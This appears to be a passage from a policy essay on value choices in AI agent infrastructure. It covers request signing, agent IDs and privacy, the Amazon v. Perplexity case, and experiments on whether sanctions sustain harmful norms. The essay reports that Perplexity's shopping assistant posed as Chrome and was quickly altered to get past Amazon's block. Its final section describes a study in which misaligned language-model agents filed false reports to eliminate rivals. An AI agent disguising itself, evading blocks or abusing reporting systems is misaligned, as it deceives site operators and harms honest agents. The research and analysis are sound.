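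It also makes waiting look better by assuming that people learn the right values without running a system. *The value of waiting in lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2004) treats a law as an investment that lawmakers can't fully recover if it turns out badly. Delay has value because the law's benefits are uncertain, but it also means going without them for a time. In one version of the model, lawmakers learn from putting the law into effect. If people could learn the right values only by running a system, those who waited would still face a 40 per cent chance of error in period two. A rigid system built then would yield 10 − 40 × 0.4 = −6, so they would do better to build nothing and get 0. Even a rigid system built at once would be better than that, because it yields 4.

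### What the positions disagree about

Much of the debate about lock-in comes down to different guesses about three quantities in this example.

- The chance that the values prove wrong (p). People who fear early lock-in think p is high, because a small group of engineers and companies is making choices for everyone else. Hadfield thinks a register can leave most disputed values open, which implies a low p.
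- The cost of waiting, which is 10 units in the example. Hadfield thinks it is high. If it were 20, the flexible system would beat waiting at p = 0.4 even if revision never worked. If it were 5, q would have to be above 0.93.
- The chance that revision succeeds (q). Sceptics about lock-in think q is often high without any special design, so paying k may be a waste. Those who fear lock-in think q is low whatever designers do. Supporters of planned revision think designers and lawmakers can raise it.

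Better forecasts alone cannot determine p. *Evidence-First Regulation* recommends that regulators distinguish what they can estimate, what they must learn by observation and what is a value judgement. A payment network can probably estimate losses from fraud, but somebody would have to observe how many honest customers an ID rule turns away. How many such customers it is acceptable to lose to stop one fraud is a value judgement, so two people who agree on all the numbers could still disagree about whether the rule had proved wrong.

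There is some evidence that waiting is already causing problems. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customers' accounts because the banks can't tell what the customer authorised. In *From TCP/IP to MCP*, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) warn that security flaws in agent protocols will become harder to fix as more people adopt them. Their main example is the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. It had more than 70,000 potential servers about 15 months after Anthropic released it in November 2024, whereas the internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts. Such rapid growth is a reason to fix security early, but it also leaves less time to correct a bad value choice before many people depend on it.

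Bucknall and colleagues also found that a small number of people and companies control decisions about agent protocols. A small group can agree on a change quickly, so q may be high for changes its members want and low for those they don't. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) modestly supports the idea that planning can raise q. In the six cases of AI governance it compares, the ability to correct a system appeared to depend on how people had designed the institutions around it.

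### Objections from both sides

Critics of early building worry that a promise of revision will win support for a system that nobody ever revises. Even with an amendment procedure, q can be much lower than it looks, because somebody has to notice the harm, the people in charge have to agree to act, and the shops have to adopt the change. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, q is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. With q that low, building early doesn't beat waiting when p is 0.4.

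Noticing the harm may be the hardest step. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a paper on limits to what language models may write, points out that a restriction can suppress the warning that would have exposed its defect. A lack of criticism is therefore poor evidence that the restriction works well. For example, a shop that blocks all messages from unregistered agents will also block one trying to report a fault in the registration system.

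People who want firm enforcement worry instead that companies will have less reason to obey a rule they expect to change. Suppose complying costs $100,000 and would save a company $150,000 in fines. If the company sees an even chance that the government will drop the rule before fining anyone, the expected saving falls to $75,000, and it may decide not to comply. Parson also found that regulators have managed some dangerous technologies well because precaution was built deeply into equipment and routines, as in civil aviation. This suggests making the protection of secret keys and the right to appeal hard to change, and the rules about which agents may trade easier to change. People would still have to agree on which rules should be hard to change.

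Every planned review is also a chance to lobby, and payment networks are much better placed to do so than the customers whom shops turn away. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge saw that unequal funding gives some interests more expert help, but he did not explain how weaker groups could influence decisions. In the six cases that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* compares, institutional design did more for the ability to correct mistakes than for legitimacy or protection against domination, so a system could become easier to change without becoming fairer.

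A partial remedy is to give somebody a financial interest in the right kind of revision. Wansley argues in *Virtuous Capture* (2015) that laws can create or strengthen interest groups that profit from justified regulation, and that this helped overcome industry opposition on air bags, toxic waste and climate change. For instance, a legislature could pay independent testers each time they find a group of honest customers whom shops wrongly reject. The testers would then have evidence to present at the reviews and a reason to attend.

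Collingridge wanted interest groups to share power, each with a veto. Customers could then block a change that the payment networks wanted, but the networks could also block a correction that customers needed.

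## Which value choices current agent systems already make

Many of the value choices in current agent systems are in details that look purely technical, such as which computer signs a request. Web Bot Auth, a scheme for signing web requests, and the programmes Cloudflare has built around it contain many such choices. Cloudflare stands between many websites and their visitors to filter out malicious traffic, so its settings affect what many agents can reach. Amazon made very different choices for its own shop and went to court over them.

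### How Web Bot Auth signs a request

Cloudflare proposed the scheme in May 2025 because the older ways of recognising a bot were unreliable. The name in a bot's user-agent string, a line of text sent with each request, is easy to fake. IP addresses change, and several companies may share one. A bot's developer could agree a secret with individual websites, but not with millions of them.

Suppose that Dana's shopping agent runs on its company's computers and visits a shop.

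1. The company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at its own web address.
2. Before the agent asks for a page, its software adds a line to the request that gives the address of the directory.
3. The software adds another line that lists which parts of the request the signature will cover, when it was made, when it expires and which key made it. A tag marks the signature as a way of identifying a bot.
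4. The software uses the private key to compute a signature over all of these details and the shop's domain name, and attaches it to the request.
5. The shop, or Cloudflare on its behalf, looks up the public key and checks the signature and the expiry time. Only someone with the private key could have made a signature that passes.
6. The shop applies its own rules, and lets the agent in, slows it down or turns it away.

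Dana appears nowhere in these steps. Cloudflare's sample signature also doesn't cover which page the agent requested or what it sent, so it would be poor evidence that the agent ordered thirty laptops and not one. The underlying standard lets a signer cover both, so leaving them out is a choice about how much a signature should prove. The expiry time is another choice, because a thief who copies a signature can reuse it at the same shop until it expires. One of Cloudflare's sample signatures lasts about three hours, while its sample code sets the expiry at five minutes.

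Cloudflare also considered having the agent present a certificate while the connection is being set up, but it prioritized signatures, largely because websites could adopt them more easily. That is a sensible reason, but ease of adoption also gives a scheme an early lead.

### What counts as one agent

Designers choose what an agent's ID or signature identifies. The agent ID that Chan and colleagues proposed identifies one running copy of an agent. Cloudflare's signed-agents programme, announced in August 2025, identifies the platform that the agent runs on. In *The age of agents*, Lee distinguished signed agents from the "verified bots" Cloudflare already recognised. A verified bot does a job for its owner, such as indexing pages for a search engine. A signed agent takes directions from many different users, and the platform signs for all of them. The first members were ChatGPT agent, Goose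 (an open-source agent from the payments company Block) and two companies that rent out browsers for agents, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

When a platform's customers all share one key, blocking that key punishes every customer for what one did. Suppose a platform has 10,000 customers with 20 users each, and one customer's agents flood a shop with orders. If the shop blocks the platform's key, it turns away the agents of all 200,000 users because of the agents of 20.

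Giving each customer a separate key would fix this. According to Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025), Amazon's cloud business plans to do so for AgentCore Browser, its browser for agents. The key is only a pseudonym and doesn't identify individual users, but this protects privacy less when the customer is small. If a company has 5,000 staff, sites can't tell from the key which of them is using the agent. If the customer is a consultant who works alone, the key can be used to link her visits across sites.

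Choosing what an ID should identify is harder when agents can start other agents. If Dana's agent starts a helper with its own ID, revoking that ID achieves little, because the agent can start another helper a second later. If all the helpers share one ID, revoking it because of a fault in one helper stops the whole job. The right unit depends on the purpose of the ID. An ID used for liability has to lead to a person or company that can pay, while one used to stop a fault should identify the smallest part of the system that will stay stopped once the ID is revoked.

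Signing requests raises another difficulty when an agent runs on a user's own laptop. If every copy of the software contained the developer's private key, a user could extract it and sign requests in the developer's name. If each copy had its own key instead, every shop could recognise that laptop. The designers of IPv6 ran into the same problem when they put a hardware number in each address.

Engineers have to choose what counts as one agent, because there is no natural fact about it. Treating a whole platform as one agent protects users' privacy but spreads the blame for one customer's mistakes across the platform. If each customer or laptop counts as a separate agent, the blame is narrower but more is revealed about users.

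### Who gets in, and who keeps the list

A website must decide how to treat agents it doesn't recognise. Cloudflare's registry proposal describes an arrangement in which the website lets everyone in by default and acts if an operator makes too many requests, for instance by slowing it down or contacting it. Amazon's shop is much stricter. Its terms require agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that identifies itself may therefore look at a laptop on Amazon but may not log in to its user's account and buy it.

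Using a list falls between these policies. Under Cloudflare's programme, an operator fills in a form, the platform's requests must carry valid signatures, and the agents must comply with Cloudflare's policy. Lee said that large customers would soon be able to allow or block all signed agents as a group. That would be convenient for a shop that has never heard of most of them, but one decision by Cloudflare could then admit an agent to every shop that uses the setting, or shut it out. Cloudflare's own automated browsing product was in the new category from the first day, so Cloudflare competes with other companies on the list it keeps.

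Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* praises the signatures but objects to this arrangement. It describes a programme in which operators have to apply, meet a policy and generate enough traffic. Cloudflare removes inactive entries and restores them when they become active again. On this account, new and specialised agents start at a disadvantage. An agent that helps people with their tax returns every April might be removed from the list every summer without having done anything wrong.

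In Cloudflare's registry format, a registry is a plain text file that lists the web addresses where agents publish their keys. Anyone can write one and put it on a website or send it by email, and a shop's software can read several at once. A university could list research agents, and a consumer group could list agents it had tested. Cloudflare says it wants an open system of curators that doesn't lock in its customers. It also proposes a contact card for each agent, which the operator fills in with a name, an email address, a purpose and an expected number of requests.

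Anyone can use the format without Cloudflare's permission, which is a good reply to the complaint that Cloudflare controls the technology but a weaker reply to the complaint about gatekeeping. Publishing a list takes an afternoon, but getting 50,000 shops to read it could take years, and most of them will probably keep their security service's default setting. Even with an open file format, a list becomes more valuable as more shops use it, because a developer who appears only on the consumer group's list can reach only the shops that consult it.

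A shop can also use a list of keys to identify an agent and then decide for itself whether to deal with it. Being on the list need not imply approval. The list becomes a problem when shops treat an agent's absence from it as a reason to refuse.

Several parties can cut an agent off. The operator can withdraw the agent's key or let it expire, and the key on Cloudflare's sample card lasts thirty days. Cloudflare can remove the agent from its list, and each shop can block it. Lee's announcement included instructions for applying to the list but no appeal process for operators who lose their place. But Cloudflare publishes the list, with the traffic it observes from each agent, so outsiders can see who is on it.

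### What an agent ID gives away

An ID that leaves out the user's name can still expose her. Flanagan argued in December 2026 that agents may reveal more than ordinary browsing does, because an agent passes on its user's purpose as well as her clicks. An airline learns little from a person looking at flights, but an agent might tell it that the traveller has a particular medical condition, can't pay above a certain amount, and has to arrive in time for a job interview she is keeping from her employer.

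No single business needs all of that. The airline may need to know about the medical condition, a hotel only the dates, and the hiring company only when she will arrive. But if each of them records the same agent ID, anyone who obtains all three sets of records can link them and learn all of it. Flanagan is particularly worried about identifiers that let services match a person's activities in this way, after years of effort to limit tracking across websites. She also worries about the information that parties exchange to establish trust in an agent, even when nobody intends to identify the user.

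Storing a user's instruction for auditors can also expose her private information. A shop that receives a full copy of Dana's instruction learns that she would have paid $600 for a laptop it was about to offer at $520. In a better design, the company would keep the instruction and give the shop only the part it needs to check, and a court could obtain the rest.

Even the fact that a visitor is using an agent can be sensitive. One of Flanagan's examples is a person who needs help using websites because of a disability. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for web pages, advises designers not to let websites detect that a visitor uses assistive technology. A rule that every agent must announce itself conflicts with that advice when the agent is the assistive technology, and a shop that bars agents from its checkout may bar this customer altogether.

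### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first American appeals ruling on AI agents and hacking law arose from a dispute over whether a shopping agent must identify itself. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional Assistant that can find and buy products. The Assistant logged in as Amazon's customers, so Amazon knew whose accounts it was using but couldn't easily tell whether a person or software was doing the clicking. This was the opposite of the problem with Web Bot Auth, which reveals the software but hides the person.

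Amazon's lawyer set out the company's version of events on 31 October 2025 in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025). By this account, Perplexity agreed in November 2024 to stop placing orders through Amazon accounts that it managed itself. In August 2025, Amazon found that Perplexity's Assistant was operating in customers' own accounts while identifying itself as Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity refused to identify the Assistant, and Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got round the block.

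Kaba gave several reasons why agents should identify themselves. Security researchers had shown that attackers could hijack the Assistant and steal data. The Assistant also might not choose the best price or delivery, and it didn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. Identification would also let Amazon monitor agents and restrict harmful ones. In a public statement, Amazon said that shopping agents should "respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate".

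Amazon's two demands are separable. A law could require agents to identify themselves and also forbid shops to refuse them without good reason. Without such a law, an agent that identifies itself makes it possible for the shop to turn it away. *Tool or Intruder* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) notes that the user-agent string Perplexity declined to use would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon's security concerns were reasonable, but it also had a commercial interest, because an agent that goes straight to the right product bypasses the advertisements. Amazon also has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which shops on other retailers' websites.

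Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Judge Maxine Chesney thought it was a close question but decided that Amazon would probably win. On 9 March 2026 she issued an injunction that barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) traces her reasoning to *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which the appeals court held that permission from Facebook's users was not enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own.

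The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it while considering Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

The appeal depended on what counts as one agent. Kaba's letter had used "Comet AI" for the whole product. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed by a digital rights group (EFF) that supported Perplexity, divides the product into three parts: a browser on the user's computer, an Assistant inside the browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. The Assistant reads the page the browser has displayed, sends information about it to Perplexity, and receives instructions. EFF warned that Amazon's reading of the law would give companies "veto power" over how people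 use public information on their websites.

On 4 August 2026, a panel of three judges unanimously cancelled the injunction. Its reasoning, as Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets it out, went roughly as follows:

- Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.
- The law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without permission, and the Assistant is a tool, however advanced it may be.
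- The person who gained access was therefore the user, with the Assistant's help. Sending instructions to the Assistant did not amount to entering Amazon's computers.
- The same law carries criminal penalties, so the court had to resolve any ambiguity against liability. Amazon's reading might have exposed users to prosecution for sending agents to their own accounts.

The California claim failed for the same reason. According to HaystackID, the judges also found Amazon's evidence of lasting harm abstract and noted that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the security risks. On 10 September, the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

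In their ruling, the judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They did not decide whether the access was authorised, whether Perplexity could be liable under contract or tort law, or whether a company with more control over its agent might count as entering the site itself. HaystackID points out that they also never resolved the dispute over the user-agent string, because it no longer mattered once they had decided that the user was the one entering the site. They sent the case back to Judge Chesney's court and confirmed in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

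That footnote shifts some of the risk to customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asked whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He saw no easy answer. If every website could set its own legal barriers, people might break the law by accident while doing ordinary errands. But Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and website owners need a way to repel attacks.

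### Did the law act before the system hardened?

The case somewhat supports the view that law can correct a choice early. The appeals court reversed the injunction less than five months after the judge issued it. Since the injunction had never taken effect, no company had redesigned its agents to comply.

However, the court withdrew a legal penalty without changing the norm that agents should identify themselves. The ruling does not suggest that agents may honestly call themselves Chrome or that shops must admit them. Amazon can still require identification in its terms, close the accounts of customers who break that rule, and try to detect their agents. If other large shops adopt the same rule, the norm could become firmly established without hacking law.

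The ruling may also become outdated. Wu objects that where an agent runs is a poor test, because agents are moving from users' computers to their providers' servers. ChatGPT's agent, for example, works on its own virtual computer. Wu would ask instead whom the agent was acting for. A provider would inherit the user's permission unless it had used the session for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product. An advantage of this test is that moving the software to another machine wouldn't change the result. A shop would find it harder to apply, since it never sees what the user asked for, but Wu thinks server records and the evidence companies must hand over in a lawsuit could usually settle the question.

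In the meantime, the ruling has given developers a reason to run agents on users' devices. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and other people's websites. Developers who follow this advice will move more agents to users' devices, where a company's signing key is hardest to protect. Cloud platforms that sign their requests do the most to identify themselves, yet their legal position is the least certain. The judges intended a narrow decision about one product, but it could still influence how companies build other agents.

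Appealing also takes resources. Perplexity had the money and lawyers to get the injunction suspended within about a week. A two-person company that Cloudflare or Amazon shut out would have much more trouble getting a court to hear its case, and a customer whose agent failed at the checkout would probably not try.

### The choices side by side

The alternatives in the table are designs that would also work, though some would cost more.

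| Question | What a current design does | Alternative | Who gains from the current design | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose identity does a signature carry? | Cloudflare's signed agents: the platform's | The running copy's or the user's | Users, who share a key with many others | Innocent customers, if a shop blocks the whole platform |
| Do a platform's customers share a key? | AgentCore Browser: separate keys planned | One key for everyone | Shops, which can block one bad customer | People who work alone and become easier to track |
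| What happens to unknown agents? | Cloudflare's registry proposal: admit them and act on heavy traffic | Refuse them until a trusted list includes them | New developers | The first shops to meet a harmful agent |
| What may an identified agent do? | Amazon's terms: visit public pages only | Anything its user may do | Amazon, which keeps control of the checkout | Customers who want an outside agent to buy for them |
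| Who keeps the list? | Cloudflare, which takes applications | Several independent lists | Shops that want somebody else to do the vetting | Developers who don't qualify |
| Where is the record of a task? | Comet: partly on the user's device and partly with Perplexity | Wholly on the user's device | Perplexity, which can process pages on its own servers | Users, who don't control the whole record |
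| How does an agent lose access? | A shop or list-keeper can cut it off at once | A limited suspension, then an independent appeal | Shops under attack | Developers cut off by mistake |

The division of records in Comet can affect what evidence is available in a dispute. HaystackID notes that the user's instructions, the pages visited and the buttons pressed may be stored on a provider's servers and subject to its deletion rules. If Amazon sued Dana for breaking its terms, the best evidence of what she told her agent to do might have been on the servers of a company that wasn't part of the case and had already erased it.

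### Which choices the technology forces

Cryptography does force a few of these choices. A shop can't check a signature unless it knows which key to use and has some reason to trust whoever supplied it. Somebody has to keep the private key secret. Revoking a credential works only if those who rely on it find out. The designers also have to choose what unit to identify, and every shop needs a policy on unknown agents, since doing nothing lets them in.

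The technology does not determine which unit to use, who keeps the list, what the default is or whether there is an appeal. A shop can also hold somebody responsible without learning the user's name. At least three methods allow this, and two of them are widely used for other purposes.

The simplest option is to give Dana's agent a different number at each shop. OpenID Connect, a common login standard, already lets an identity provider identify the same person by a different number on each website, and Dana's company could do the same for her agent. Two shops that compared records would find no number in common, and a court could still order the company to reveal who was behind a particular purchase. But the company may be able to see every shop her agent uses.

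Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardised in 2024, removes this weakness but gives up some accountability. Dana's device generates a random number, disguises it and sends it to an issuer that has some reason to trust her. The issuer signs the disguised number, and her device then removes the disguise. The result is a token, a number with a valid signature from an issuer that has never seen it. A website can verify that the issuer vouched for somebody, but even the issuer and the website together can't work out from the token who it was. Apple has used this method since 2022 to let people skip the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. It would suit an agent that only reads pages but not one that signs contracts, because nobody could trace the person responsible.

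Group signatures, which cryptographers introduced in 1991, come closer to what a court would want. Any member of a group can sign, and the shop learns only that some member did. A designated party holds a key that can reveal who signed. Shops could deal with anonymous agents every day, and a judge could order the key-holder to name an agent that caused serious harm. Websites have used this method much less, and it requires someone to decide who should hold the key. That choice matters because a government, a bank and a consumer group would each use the key differently.

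None of these methods hides Dana completely. A shop that delivers a laptop to her home has her address, and her card payment leaves another record. The methods help most before she buys anything, when her agent is asking about medical treatments, flats or jobs.

Privacy and safety do conflict in one way, because comparing faults across shops requires some way to connect the cases. Designers can reduce this conflict by choosing what to make visible. An ID could include the software's version number, which many thousands of users share, and leave out anything unique to Dana. Investigators could then find the faulty version without tracking any of its users.

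These choices also differ in how much a late correction can repair. A shop can change how it treats unknown agents by editing a setting, and if it dislikes Cloudflare's list, it can add another. But if shops have spent five years recording the same number for Dana wherever her agent went, a new format will protect only her future purchases. The records that other people already hold can still be linked by the old number.

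## Whether sanctions sustain good and bad norms alike

Theory gives little reason to expect sanctions to sustain only useful rules, and most experiments on people and on artificial agents offer little support for it. If sanctions did work that way, shops might keep cutting off agents that break a sensible rule but soon stop enforcing a silly one. Bad norms would then fade by themselves, and early enforcement would be much less worrying.

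### Cooperation "or anything else"

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, modelled how punishment can sustain costly behaviour in large groups. They found that if punishment is strong enough, it can sustain any behaviour, including one that does not benefit the group.

The condition at the heart of this is simple. Let c be the cost of complying with a rule, q the chance that somebody penalises a person who breaks it, and F the size of the penalty. Complying pays when

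q × F > c.

The rule's effect on other people doesn't appear in the condition at all.

Suppose that shops expect every agent's order to carry a stamp, which costs the agent's company $1 and conveys no information. A company that omits the stamp has a 10 per cent chance of losing $15. The expected penalty is $1.50, so the company buys the stamp, and at a million orders a year it spends $1 million on useless stamps. It would make the same decision if the stamp prevented a great deal of fraud against other people, because it would still compare the $1 price with the $1.50 penalty. If shops noticed only 5 per cent of missing stamps, the expected penalty would fall to 75 cents and the company would stop buying them.

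A shop that punishes by refusing an unstamped order loses a sale, so it would prefer to leave the refusing to its competitors. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, people who cooperate but never punish can take advantage of those who do both. One solution in Boyd and Richerson's model is to punish people who fail to punish. If accepting the order would earn the shop $3 but carry a 5 per cent chance of a $100 fine from its payment network, the shop does better on average by refusing. Once nearly everyone complies, there are few orders to refuse, so enforcement costs very little.

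People who enforce rules miss some violations and don't bother to punish others, so a pointless rule has some chance of fading. Automatic checks would remove much of that chance. If software inspects every order, q is close to 1, and a penalty slightly above $1 is enough to keep the stamp in use.

Useful norms may still win, but something besides the sanction has to favour them. *The Evolution of Norms* argues that anyone who explains norms by their benefits to the group has to name a selective pressure, such as competition that drives badly run firms out of business. It also mentions codes of revenge and vendetta, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that all norms serve the group. Competition might eliminate the useless stamp if customers moved to shops that did without it, but not if a payment network required it everywhere.

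Without such a pressure, the starting point can matter more than what most people want. Helbing, Yu and colleagues (2014), in *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences*, simulated a population in which 80 per cent preferred one behaviour and 20 per cent preferred another, and everyone gained by matching the people they met. When half of each group started out doing what they preferred, the majority's choice became the norm. When 90 per cent of the minority but only 25 per cent of the majority started out that way, the minority's choice became the norm.

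In that second case, however, 78 per cent of the population already behaved as the minority preferred when the simulation began. The simulation is therefore better at explaining how an unpopular norm survives than how it starts. With agent IDs, a security company could get a norm started by switching on a default setting for most of its customers.

### A game in which giving does harm

*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) tested the "anything else" part on 232 students at Monash University in Melbourne, using a modified public goods game. Economists use this game to study cooperation. In the usual version, players can pay money into a common pot, and the experimenter increases the total and shares it equally among them. The group does best if everybody pays in everything, but each player does best by paying in nothing. Many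 earlier experiments had found that players contribute more when they can punish each other.

Abbink and colleagues changed the returns so that contributing no longer helped the group. The students played in 58 groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round a player received 30 units, worth four Australian cents each, and could put up to 20 of them into the pot. In the harmful version, each unit paid in returned 0.2 units to every player, including the giver. The giver lost 0.8, the other three gained 0.6 between them, and the group lost 0.2. In the neutral version, each unit paid in returned 0.25 to every player, so the group neither gained nor lost.

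About half of the groups could also punish. After seeing what everyone had contributed, a player could spend one unit to take three from another player.

| Version of the game | Groups | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Harmful | 30 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Punishment raised contributions in both versions by more than chance would easily explain. Of the 116 students who could punish, 83 did so at least once. Most punishment came from people who contributed more than the others in their group, and it fell mostly on those who contributed less. Revenge was an unlikely motive because players' identifiers changed every round, so nobody could tell who had punished them. When asked afterwards, players mostly mentioned fairness or getting others to contribute.

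The size of the penalties fits the simple condition fairly well. Players who gave less than the others received about 1.2 penalty points a round, while those who gave more received 0.35. The difference cost a low contributor about 2.6 units, enough to justify contributing roughly three more units but far from enough to justify contributing all 20. This helps to explain why harmful contributions rose only to 3.4. The penalties in Abbink and colleagues' experiment strengthened a bad norm, but most players did not follow it fully.

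Before subtracting the cost of punishment, students in the harmful version earned 10.8 units (about 43 cents) less over the whole game with punishment than without it. The punishment did more damage than the contributions, destroying an average of 39 units per person in the first 19 rounds. Groups handed out an average of 39 penalty points in those rounds, and each point destroyed four units in total between the punisher and the target. A few groups account for much of this, since the median was only 12 points and one group handed out 277.

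### What the players thought was right

Players could have been using threats to extract money, with no norm involved. To check, Abbink and colleagues asked another 115 people to judge how appropriate each possible contribution was in the harmful game. They paid a bonus for picking the most common answer, which gave people a reason to report what they thought the group believed and not just their own opinion. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, even though it was the best choice for both the player and the group.

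People who had read only the game's rules, which included no punishment, already held this view, so punishment didn't create the norm. The players probably brought it from ordinary life, where giving to a common fund usually helps. The experiment is good evidence that people will enforce a familiar norm even where it does harm, but weaker evidence about whether enforcement can make people accept an unfamiliar one.

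It does give some support to the claim that enforced rules come to seem right. Some of the judges saw a record of a real group's first 19 rounds before judging the last round. When the game had no punishment, judges who saw a record were significantly more tolerant of contributing nothing than judges who saw only the rules, but when the game had punishment, the difference was too small to be sure of. Among the 30 judges who saw records of games with punishment, those who saw more punishment more strongly condemned contributing nothing (a correlation of about 0.67). But the records covered only 15 groups, and groups that punished heavily may have differed in other ways that influenced the judges.

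The experiment shows that punishment did not eliminate a harmful norm over 20 rounds in which the players couldn't talk to each other, change the rules or appoint somebody else to punish. It can't show that the norm would survive if they could do any of these things.

### When wasteful behaviour earns rewards

Enforcement systems for agents will also use rewards. A payment network might charge lower fees to shops that require its credential, or a marketplace might rank certified agents higher. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* (Kamijo, Kira and Nitta, 2020) added rewards to the harmful game in an experiment with 132 students at Kochi University of Technology in Japan. Depending on the treatment, a player could spend four points either to take 12 from another player or to give them 12. Players kept the same identifiers throughout, so they could build reputations, as agents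 with lasting IDs could.

| What players could do | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Neither punish nor reward | 3.9 | 29.2 |
| Punish | 5.4 | 25.9 |
| Reward | 7.2 | 40.6 |
| Both | 10.8 | 36.6 |

Rewards significantly increased wasteful contributions. Punishment also seemed to increase them, but the effect was small enough to be due to chance. With only eight or nine groups per treatment, Kamijo and colleagues could easily have missed a real effect. The evidence that punishment alone supports harmful contributions therefore comes mainly from the Melbourne experiment.

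The players who could reward each other wasted more points on contributions but still ended up with more points overall. In groups that could do both, each player lost about two points a round from contributions and gained about ten from exchanging rewards. They would have earned even more by rewarding each other and contributing nothing, but they tended to reward people who contributed.

Participants may not have noticed that contributing was wasteful, so Kamijo and colleagues ran a second study with 116 students and made some of them work out that everyone would get 16 points if all contributed fully and 20 if nobody did. When players could neither punish nor reward, those who had done this calculation contributed almost nothing, averaging 0.4 compared with 4.7 among those who hadn't. When they could do both, the averages were 9.3 and 14.0. Even students who had worked out the waste kept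 contributing when it was a way to earn goodwill.

This makes a bad norm harder to remove than the stamp example suggests. If the useless stamp also gets a company faster payment and better treatment in disputes, the company has a good reason to defend it. A reformer would need to preserve those benefits without the stamp. Kamijo and colleagues similarly suggest offering people a less harmful substitute.

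### A pointless taboo that helped

A pointless rule can even be useful, according to an older experiment with artificial agents. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes agents trained by trial and error in a simple grid world. Co-author Gillian Hadfield argues for building legal infrastructure first. The agents had no language and initially knew nothing about rules, so they were very different from today's AI agents.

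The agents gathered berries of 24 colours for four points each. One colour was poisonous, but only after 100 time steps, when it cut the value of every later berry to one point. Agents could also fire a beam that cost them 20 points and took 35 from the target. The researchers compared three sets of rules:

- With no taboo, agents had to discover the poisonous colour by themselves, and they never learned to avoid it.
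- With a taboo on the poisonous berry, an agent that ate one changed colour in the eyes of the others. Anyone who hit it with the beam gained 15 points overall. Agents first learned to punish and then learned to avoid the berry.
- With a second taboo, on a harmless berry, agents avoided the poison better than with one taboo. They were also less likely to relapse into punishing agents that had done nothing wrong.

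The taboo on the harmless berry gave agents more practice at enforcement. It raised the group's total reward only in the middle stages of training, before the burden of enforcing a useless rule offset the benefit. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, the version published in 2022, says more broadly in its abstract that the extra taboo "further improves overall returns".

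The agents learned to enforce both taboos because enforcing either one earned the same 15 points. Until an agent understood the poison, it couldn't tell the useful rule from the silly one. But the researchers had written both rules into the environment and fixed the reward for enforcing them, so the agents couldn't abandon the silly one. The experiment supports the idea that enforcement is a general skill people can apply to any rule, but it gives no reason to think a silly rule would last once agents could change what they punished.

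### Language model agents that misuse enforcement

Agents built on language models can read a rule, and they can also look for ways to exploit it. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, put such agents into three simulated settings for 15 rounds and told them which norms to follow:

- Marketing agents wrote social media posts and competed for users' votes, under norms adapted from Meta's advertising policies.
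- Chatbots competed to give the answer users preferred, under norms adapted from OpenAI's policies.
- Fishing agents shared a lake that could collapse from overfishing, under norms adapted from a United Nations code for responsible fisheries.

Half of the agents were misaligned, meaning they were disposed to behave in ways their designers would not want. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of these agents by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They produced others with prompts that ranged from telling an agent to win at all costs to directly telling it to abuse the reporting system.

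In the simplest mechanism, any report permanently removed the accused agent, and misaligned agents used this to get rid of competitors. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the specially trained agents filed many false reports, although no one had trained them to do so. Well-behaved agents disappeared nearly as fast as misaligned ones. In the fishing setting, the trained agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because removing an agent that overfished left more fish for them. But agents that had only been told to win aggressively filed false reports there, which removed every fishing agent within three rounds.

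Ye and Steinhardt then tried four better mechanisms. "Checked" had a small language model verify each report. "Backfire" also removed any agent whose report the verifier rejected. "RepVote" gave each agent a reputation based on its past reports, and the verifier examined an accused agent only when its accusers' reputations added up to at least two thirds. An agent with v valid and f false reports had a reputation of

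(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

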